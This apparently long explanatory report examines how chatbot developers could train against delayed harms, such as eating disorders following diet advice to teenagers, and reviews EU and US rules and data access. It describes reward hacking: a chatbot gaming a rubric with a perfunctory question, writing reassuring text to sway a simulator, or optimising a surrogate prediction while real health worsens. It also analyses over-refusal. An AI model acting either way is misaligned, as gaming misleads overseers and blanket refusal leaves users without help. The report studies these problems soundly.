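| Simulator 2: dieting is only a sign of risk | 18.1 | 18.1 |

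The first simulator favours asking questions. In the second, the two answers are equally safe, so the more popular one wins.

Even the first simulator might not change how the chatbot behaves. Liang and colleagues' judge compares one pair of episodes at a time. Among 10,000 pairs, only about 23 would show a girl who fell ill with the plan but stayed well with the questions, and the judge would prefer the questions in those. In the other 9,977, her health would be the same either way, and the judge would choose on other grounds. If 60% of those choices favoured the plan, it would win 5,986 comparisons, instead of the 6,000 it would win if health never affected the choice, and the reward model would still score it higher.

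To avoid this, the developer could simulate many futures for each answer and reward the chatbot according to the totals. Someone then has to decide how much an illness counts. If the immediate plan satisfied 100 more girls per 1,000 and made 2.3 more ill, the questions would score higher as long as one eating disorder counted for more than about 43 disappointed users, which most people would probably accept.

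The simulator also has to stay independent of the chatbot's claims. In the shopping tests, it needed to know only which product the customer had chosen, but in the diet example, it would have to read the plan to work out what the girl would eat. If the simulator is a language model, it might simulate better results for a plan described as gentle and approved by doctors than for the same meals without that description. Training could then teach the chatbot to write reassuring descriptions.

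Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not capture long, complicated chains of cause and effect. They suggest future simulations should adapt to the user and the situation. This would make the simulated girl more realistic, but it would not reveal a harm that is missing from the research behind the simulator.

### Turning late evidence into rules

A developer can train on evidence that took years to collect by turning it into a written rule. For example, the developer can write a rule against very strict plans for teenagers and have a grader check every training answer against it. In Constitutional AI, a language model judges answers by written principles, and the developer trains a reward model on those judgements.

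OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced principles for users aged 13 to 17. The principles put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals and encourage support from people offline. OpenAI also says it has added safeguards that guide the model to take extra care with certain subjects, including body image and disordered eating. It planned to apply the teen protections whenever it was unsure of a user's age.

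The announcement doesn't specify whether ChatGPT should write a moderate weight-loss plan for a healthy 15-year-old. "Extra care" could mean asking a question, suggesting a visit to a doctor or refusing. Research can support a clear rule against very strict plans, but the evidence on moderate ones is too weak to show which of these responses is best.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its models to have, and it plays a central part in training. It relies more on judgement than on fixed rules. A critical commentary in Lawfare counts at least fourteen competing values that Claude has to weigh, in no particular order. They include people's autonomy and their well-being, which conflict when a teenager insists on a diet plan. Judgement can adapt to unusual cases better than fixed rules can, but it is harder for an outsider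 to test whether the model has applied it correctly.

A rule doesn't guarantee the behaviour either. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons its models fall short of the rules. Training may lag behind a new rule, accidentally teach something that contradicts it, or miss unusual situations. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. OpenAI has published a set of tests that measure how well its models follow the rules.

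When evidence of harm arrives late, written rules are easier to correct than trained habits because anyone can see which rule to change. OpenAI says it will refine its principles for teenagers in light of new research. But Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) that long-term findings rarely reach the people who set training objectives. They also point out that methods based on written principles still mostly judge single answers, whereas some harm builds up over many conversations.

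### Using a score or a prediction as the reward

A developer can also score a chatbot's answers against expert criteria and train it to earn the highest score it can. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a related idea for advice on personal matters. A grader would look for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another perspective and supporting her without endorsing everything she says. These features are easy to score, but researchers would first have to check that answers with them lead to better lives.

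A rubric that works as a test can fail as a training target. In the earlier invented rubric, a moderate plan scored 15 out of 20 and asking questions first scored 14. A chatbot trained on that rubric could learn to score all 20 points by writing the moderate plan and adding "Why do you want to lose weight?" at the end. The girl would then have her plan before she had said anything about her health. The experts could add a criterion for waiting until she replies, but the chatbot might then learn to ask one perfunctory question and ignore the answer.

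A more ambitious option is to predict the late outcome and use the prediction as the reward. Anderson and colleagues suggest training a model to predict a conversation's eventual outcome from its first part. That model could then score each answer as the chatbot writes it.

Spotify has used predictions in this way to recommend podcasts. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) describes a system that chose podcasts for the app's home screen based on how likely the user was to listen immediately. The researchers modified it to pursue longer-term goals and compared the two versions in A/B tests. *Impatient Bandits* (2023) presents an algorithm for podcasts whose lasting appeal is still unknown. The algorithm estimates long-term listening early and updates the estimate as more data arrive. A later paper, *Impatient Bandits* (2025), compares this approach with waiting for the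 complete result and shows that the possible gain depends on how informative the early data are.

Spotify can eventually check these predictions because the listening happens in its own app, but a chatbot developer normally never learns whether a girl became ill. Podcast listening is also a business outcome, and even a long-range prediction of it doesn't measure well-being. Denton and colleagues warn that recommendation systems said to optimise long-term value have mostly measured whether people keep using the service. If a chatbot developer copied this approach, it might count a girl who could not stop thinking about her weight as a success because she kept using the chatbot.

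### When training breaks the measurement

An accurate prediction can become inaccurate once a developer trains a model on it. The surrogate index in the earlier example predicted that 98% of girls who lost weight early would stay well, compared with 96% of the others. Training a chatbot to raise that prediction would reward it for making more girls lose weight early. The invented figures below show what could happen if it did so by writing stricter plans.

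| Training on the index | Girls who lose weight early | Predicted to stay well | Actually stay well | Preoccupied with food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 96.4% | 96.4% | 5% |
| A little | 30% | 96.6% | 96.5% | 5.3% |
| More | 60% | 97.2% | 94.2% | 15% |
| A lot | 90% | 97.8% | 88.8% | 35% |

The prediction improves at every step, but the girls' health improves slightly at first and then gets much worse, because the stricter plans also make more of them preoccupied with food, which the index doesn't measure. For years, the developer sees only the prediction.

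*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) reports a similar result in a business simulation. Researchers tried to train a model to restock a small business by rewarding its daily decisions on single items. The daily scores rose, but profit over 90 days fell. Each order could look sensible by itself, but the scores left out minimum-order fees, ageing stock and the cash shared by all the items. The researchers could detect the problem because the simulation ran to day 90.

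A held-out measure is one that the developer records but never uses in training. In the table, preoccupation with food could be such a measure. If the developer asked a sample of girls about it at six weeks, the rise from 5% to 15% would be a reason to stop training, even though the prediction was still improving. This works only if the measure picks up the harm and stays out of the reward. If the developer started rewarding low preoccupation scores, the chatbot might learn to discourage girls from admitting their preoccupation. The developer would then need a different measure as a check.

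Developers can also limit how far training changes the model. The standard way, which Liang and colleagues describe, is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

reward − β × log(new probability of the answer / original probability)

The penalty grows as training raises the probability of an answer. A high β keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Suppose a model originally gives a strict plan 5% of the time and a moderate one 95% of the time, and the reward model mistakenly scores the strict plan one point higher. Training to the best possible score would raise the share of strict plans to about 13% with a β of 1, and to 89% with a β of 0.2.

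The penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward but doesn't correct the reward itself, and it restrains good changes as well as bad ones. Liang and colleagues included this penalty in their training objective, and training on immediate feedback still drove true utility far below zero.

### Waiting for the real outcome

A developer could store a model's answers and reward the model once the outcomes are known. Researchers already do this with forecasts of public events. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that collects questions about the future, records a model's predictions, looks up the answers on a scheduled date and calculates the rewards. *Future-as-Label* (2026) reports that training a model on resolved events made its forecasts substantially more accurate.

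These events have clear outcomes that the model's prediction doesn't affect. A girl's health, by contrast, depends partly on the chatbot's advice and partly on many other things. In the first diet simulator, about 20 girls per 1,000 fell ill after getting the plan, but about 18 would have fallen ill after the questions too. Training on individual illnesses would penalise the plan mostly for illnesses it did not cause. If girls were randomly assigned to get the plan or the questions, the questions would be wrongly penalised in the same way, so these errors would tend to cancel out, but only across a very large number of girls.

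Recent data would also make the advice look safer than it is. Suppose 30 of 1,000 girls will develop an eating disorder within three years, spread evenly over that time. After one year, ten will have fallen ill, and the other 990 will count as healthy, including 20 who will become ill later. Advertisers have the same problem, because someone may click today and buy next week. *DMRL* (2026) summarises methods for correcting records that count such a customer as a non-buyer too early. A developer can make a similar correction only after learning from earlier users how long the illness usually takes to appear.

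Developers would do better to use late outcomes to improve whatever supplies the early reward. If a three-year trial found that asking questions first prevented illness, the developer could write that into the rules, add it to the rubric and correct the simulator. The next model could then learn from the finding in its first days of training, even if the developer had long since retired the model in the trial.

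### Who decides what is good for the user?

Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one mode trained for long-term well-being, which users could switch on. Users could also pick a role for the chatbot: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The chatbot would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it.

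The optional mode is meant to address concerns about paternalism. Anderson and colleagues accept that people disagree about what makes a good life and that a company should not impose its own view. They also concede that tracking users' well-being could become intrusive, so they would collect as little information as possible, and only from people who agree. Denton and colleagues similarly reject a single fixed idea of long-term welfare.

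Letting users choose works less well for the 15-year-old. She could select the concierge and get her plan, and the girls most determined to lose weight may be the least likely to choose a coach. OpenAI's principles for teenagers instead put safety ahead of other goals. That priority is easier to defend for a child than for an adult, but it makes the company responsible for deciding when a request is unsafe.

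### The cost of refusing

Refusing every question about weight is the simplest way for a model to avoid writing a harmful diet plan, but refusal can also do harm that the developer never sees. A teenager who is refused might turn to a worse source, such as a social media post that promotes extreme dieting. Another, whose doctor has advised her to lose weight, might give up on getting help.

The second case matters because supervised treatment of young people with obesity doesn't appear to worsen eating disorder symptoms on average. In the survey that Button and colleagues describe, most of the adolescents with obesity had also made healthier changes when they tried to lose weight by themselves. A chatbot could support such changes or help a teenager find a treatment programme.

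The first case could outweigh the benefit of refusing. In the diet simulator that treats dieting as a cause of illness, the immediate plan led to 2.3 extra illnesses per 1,000 girls by persuading 100 more to diet. Suppose a refusal would prevent all of these illnesses but lead some of the 700 girls who would diet anyway to find a severe diet elsewhere instead of following a moderate plan. In the Victorian cohort, almost 1 in 5 girls who dieted severely fell ill within a year, compared with 1 in 40 who dieted moderately. If that difference were entirely causal, refusal would do more harm than the plan once it pushed about 13 girls into severe dieting (2.3 / 0.175). The real threshold is probably higher, because some severe dieters are already becoming ill.

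Training can easily make a chatbot too cautious. If the reward penalises dangerous plans but not unhelpful refusals, the chatbot can always avoid a penalty by refusing. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) warns that vague safety policies can lead to overly broad filtering. The company released more specific policies that other developers can use to classify content, including one on harmful body ideals and behaviours.

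The reward therefore needs examples in which refusal loses points. For example, a 16-year-old might want help following her dietitian's advice, or a boy might ask how to eat well while playing more sport. When the 15-year-old asks for a weight-loss plan, a good answer could begin with questions and still offer useful help, such as advice on regular meals or how to talk to a doctor. The developer should also check what the chatbot does after she replies, because asking thoughtful questions and then always refusing would help her no more than refusing at the start.

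## Who has to look for late harms, and who holds the data?

None of the main EU or US rules clearly requires anyone to find out whether the 15-year-old became ill after a chatbot wrote her a diet plan. Some don't cover general chatbots used this way, and others require something else, such as counting referrals to crisis services. Researchers usually have neither her conversation, which the company holds, nor her diagnosis, which her health service holds.

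| Rule | Does it cover a general chatbot's diet plan? | Would anyone follow the girl? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Only if the whole chatbot counts as high-risk | Possibly, depending on guidance due in 2027 |
| EU AI Act: most powerful models | Yes, through the underlying model | No, though the company must report serious harm it learns of |
| EU Digital Services Act | Only ChatGPT's search function | No, but researchers could request data |
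| US medical device law | Not if the company offers it for general wellness | No, but regulators can order studies of some devices |
| California's companion-chatbot law | Perhaps | No |

### The EU AI Act

Post-market monitoring is the collection of evidence about a product's safety after it goes into use. Article 72 of the EU AI Act (2024) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to actively collect and analyse data on their performance throughout their lifetime, in proportion to the risk. Providers must use the data to check whether the system still complies with the Act, which is different from checking whether its users stayed well.

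The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The European Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, and could use them to ask for evidence of late harm.

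Diet advice to consumers is not on the list of sensitive uses, whose health entries concern matters such as emergency triage and insurance. EU law doesn't treat lifestyle and well-being software as a medical device either. But a general chatbot might still count as high-risk because of another use, such as sorting job applications for employers. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company that presents its system as useful for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, is treated as intending those uses too. The draft is not binding, and it is unclear whether a company whose chatbot qualified this way would also have to monitor its diet advice.

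Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents, which include serious harm to a person's health. The harm may be indirect, and elsewhere in the draft the European Commission counts chronic disease and harm to mental health as harm to health, so an eating disorder could well qualify. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report once it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. If nobody tells the provider about the girl's illness, the 15 days never begin. Even if she mentions her diagnosis to the chatbot, one case can't show that the plan probably caused it.

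A separate duty is more likely to apply to ChatGPT today. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones, must also report serious incidents. This duty has applied since August 2025, whether or not the chatbot is high-risk, but it too depends on the company knowing about the harm.

The 2026 amendments let the Commission's AI Office order a company it supervises to keep data the office needs to assess compliance, which could help with late harms. However, the office's powers expire five years after an infringement, or five years after a continuing infringement ends. If a company broke the rules once in 2028 and the resulting illness appeared in 2034, the office could no longer act.

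### Medical devices and wellness products in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress excluded software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle. In the FDA's guidance on general wellness products, helping people manage their weight is a wellness purpose, while treating obesity or an eating disorder is a medical one. Software that produces the same meal plan can therefore count as a wellness product or a medical device, depending on what the company claims it does. A general chatbot that writes a meal plan for a 15-year-old will normally count as a wellness product, if the FDA considers it at all.

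The rules for medical devices show what a duty to follow users could look like. The FDA can order the maker of a moderate- or high-risk device to study it after release if, for example, many children are likely to use it. These studies normally last up to three years, but the FDA can require longer ones for children's devices to assess effects on growth and development. It can also make long-term studies a condition of approving a high-risk device, and can order safety studies of drugs already on sale. These powers would not cover a chatbot that helped to cause an eating disorder, although they might cover an app that claimed to treat one.

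### California's count of crisis referrals

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. ChatGPT may qualify as a companion chatbot. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and, at least every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break.

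From 1 July 2027, operators must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services in the previous year and what procedures they have for handling suicidal thoughts. The report can't include personal information, and it doesn't cover eating disorders. Nobody has to find out what happened to users after the referral, so a rise in referrals could mean that more users were in danger or that the chatbot had become better at detecting them.

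### The Federal Trade Commission asked how companies measure harm

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor the negative effects of chatbots on children and teenagers. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

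The questions covered monitoring before and after release, so the answers could show whether any of the companies had followed young users over time. The FTC doesn't appear to have published any findings. It has since opened a separate investigation, described in CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Telecompaper's *FTC confirms investigation into AI companies over safety concerns* reports that an agency spokesperson confirmed it but declined to comment further. The FTC has also sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

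### Eight states sue OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa accuses ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice and coaching people towards suicide or violence. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. No court has ruled on these allegations.

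The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose civil penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models.

OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading" protections for young users and that no system can be perfect (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). It told Levy that its safeguards for teenagers are designed to reduce exposure to content about eating disorders, among other things. It also said that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity. These figures suggest that heavy use is not typical, but asking for a diet plan takes only a minute and could easily count as looking for information.

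### Proving a harm that came years later

A state suing under consumer protection law can often win by showing that a company misled the public, without proving that a particular child fell ill. A court could therefore penalise OpenAI for its safety claims without deciding whether diet plans cause eating disorders.

A girl suing over her own illness would usually have to prove much more. She would need to show what the chatbot wrote, that the company was at fault or its product defective, that such advice can cause eating disorders, and that it probably caused hers. "Probably" means more likely than not. Some US courts use population studies to judge this. If advice multiplies the risk of illness by *RR*, the share of cases among advised people that would not have occurred without it is

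(RR − 1) / RR

This share exceeds 50% only if the advice more than doubles the risk. In the earlier simulator that treated dieting as a cause of illness, writing the plan straight away caused 2.3 of the 20.4 illnesses per 1,000 girls, or about 11%. Each of the 20 girls could lose her case for lack of proof, even though the plan had made two or three of them ill. Even if a large trial found a 20% rise in risk, the share would be only 17%. A girl could have a stronger case with evidence of her own, such as a transcript in which she rejected dieting until the chatbot talked her into it.

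She might also miss the deadline for an injury claim. Deadlines vary by state, but many states pause them until a child turns 18, and some start counting only when the victim could have discovered the cause.

Many daughters of women who took DES couldn't find out which company had made their mothers' pills. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let them sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market, with each company liable in proportion to its sales. That solution depended on the pills being interchangeable. Two chatbots can answer the same user very differently, so without the transcript a court would have little basis for dividing liability between the companies.

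### Who has the conversation and who has the diagnosis

| Holder | Usually has | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot company | The conversation, its date and the model used | The diagnosis |
| Doctor, hospital or insurer | The diagnosis and its date | The conversation |
| The girl | Her own account, and access to both records while they exist | Any comparison with similar girls |
| Researchers | Whatever participants agree to share | Both records for everyone else |

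The girl is the easiest person to ask for the data. In the EU she has a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about her, and she could give researchers both her conversations and her health records. This works only if the conversations still exist, and EU data protection law also requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. Deletion protects her privacy but can destroy evidence before anyone knows it is needed.

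The company holding the data may not last either. Brinsa writes in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that a bidder in Character.AI's bankruptcy offered $10 million for a package that included the app and its users' chat histories. The deal would transfer the histories without asking users again, so teenagers would have no say in who held their conversations. A researcher who had arranged access with the old owner might have to start over with the new one.

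Lawsuits can force a company to produce records. In a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers, a US court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, and later to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. But courts usually restrict such material to the lawyers and experts in the case, and conversations without names can't be matched to diagnoses.

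The EU's Digital Services Act offers a more regular route, letting approved researchers request internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, including risks to minors and to physical and mental well-being. Researchers apply through a national regulator and have to show that they are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until the end of December to comply, according to *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026).

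The designation has a serious gap, however. The new duties apply only to ChatGPT's search function, and the 159.1 million people who use it in the EU are only some of ChatGPT's users, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). Researchers may therefore be unable to get a diet plan that the model writes without searching the web. The rules don't apply to chatbots with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Act also doesn't give researchers access to diagnoses, most of which OpenAI doesn't have.

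Another EU law, the European Health Data Space, should help with access to health records. From March 2029, researchers will be able to apply for many kinds of records under common European rules. Neither law provides for matching a girl's conversation to her diagnosis, so researchers would still need her consent or some other legal basis.

### Should companies have to follow their users?

One argument for requiring companies to look for late harms is that they otherwise have reasons not to. A company that looks must pay for the study and may produce evidence that people it harmed can use in court, while its competitors learn from the results for free. Under the EU's incident rules, a company that never looks may have nothing to report. Voluntary tests of a chatbot's answers are not a substitute, because they don't follow users over time. Waiting for proof of harm before requiring companies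 to look is also risky, because the records needed to find it may be gone by then, as they were for many women who took the drug DES.

Cost is the most obvious objection. The trial of diet advice described earlier would need about 63,000 girls at an assumed $500 each, or about $32 million. The largest AI companies could afford that, but a start-up could not. Small companies would also have too few users to learn much. A service with 2,000 teenage girls asking for diet plans couldn't detect a 20% rise in illness within a year even if it followed all of them, because that takes about 19,300 girls in each group.

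When the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI, it cited delayed technical standards and a heavier compliance burden than expected. It also extended several concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) warns that nearly 100 US state bills on chatbot safety could produce a patchwork that is hard to comply with and fails to protect children. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. But someone has to document those harms first, and late harms are the ones companies are least likely to document unless they look for them.

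Privacy is a stronger objection. If every chatbot company had to find out which of its teenage users became ill, each would have to collect their health records, and a company that went bankrupt might sell them. An independent body that links coded records, as in the proposed trial, would avoid this, but it would still need the families' consent.

Follow-up without a comparison group could also mislead people. A company that reported 20 eating disorders among 1,000 girls who received diet plans might face public outrage, even though about 18 of them would have become ill anyway. To avoid that outrage, the company might refuse to discuss weight with any teenager, including those who need help.

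These objections weigh heavily against making every developer follow every user, but much less against requiring only the largest services to keep a secure record of which version of the chatbot gave which kind of advice, and to support an independent study when there is a specific reason for concern. Teenage dieting would qualify, because the cohort studies found a large difference in risk and its cause is still disputed. The FDA's power to order studies of devices used by children is a useful precedent because the regulator decides when a study is needed. Legislators would still have to decide how long companies may keep teenagers' conversations. A three-year limit would protect privacy better than a ten-year one, but the company might delete the girl's diet plan around the time her doctor diagnosed her.
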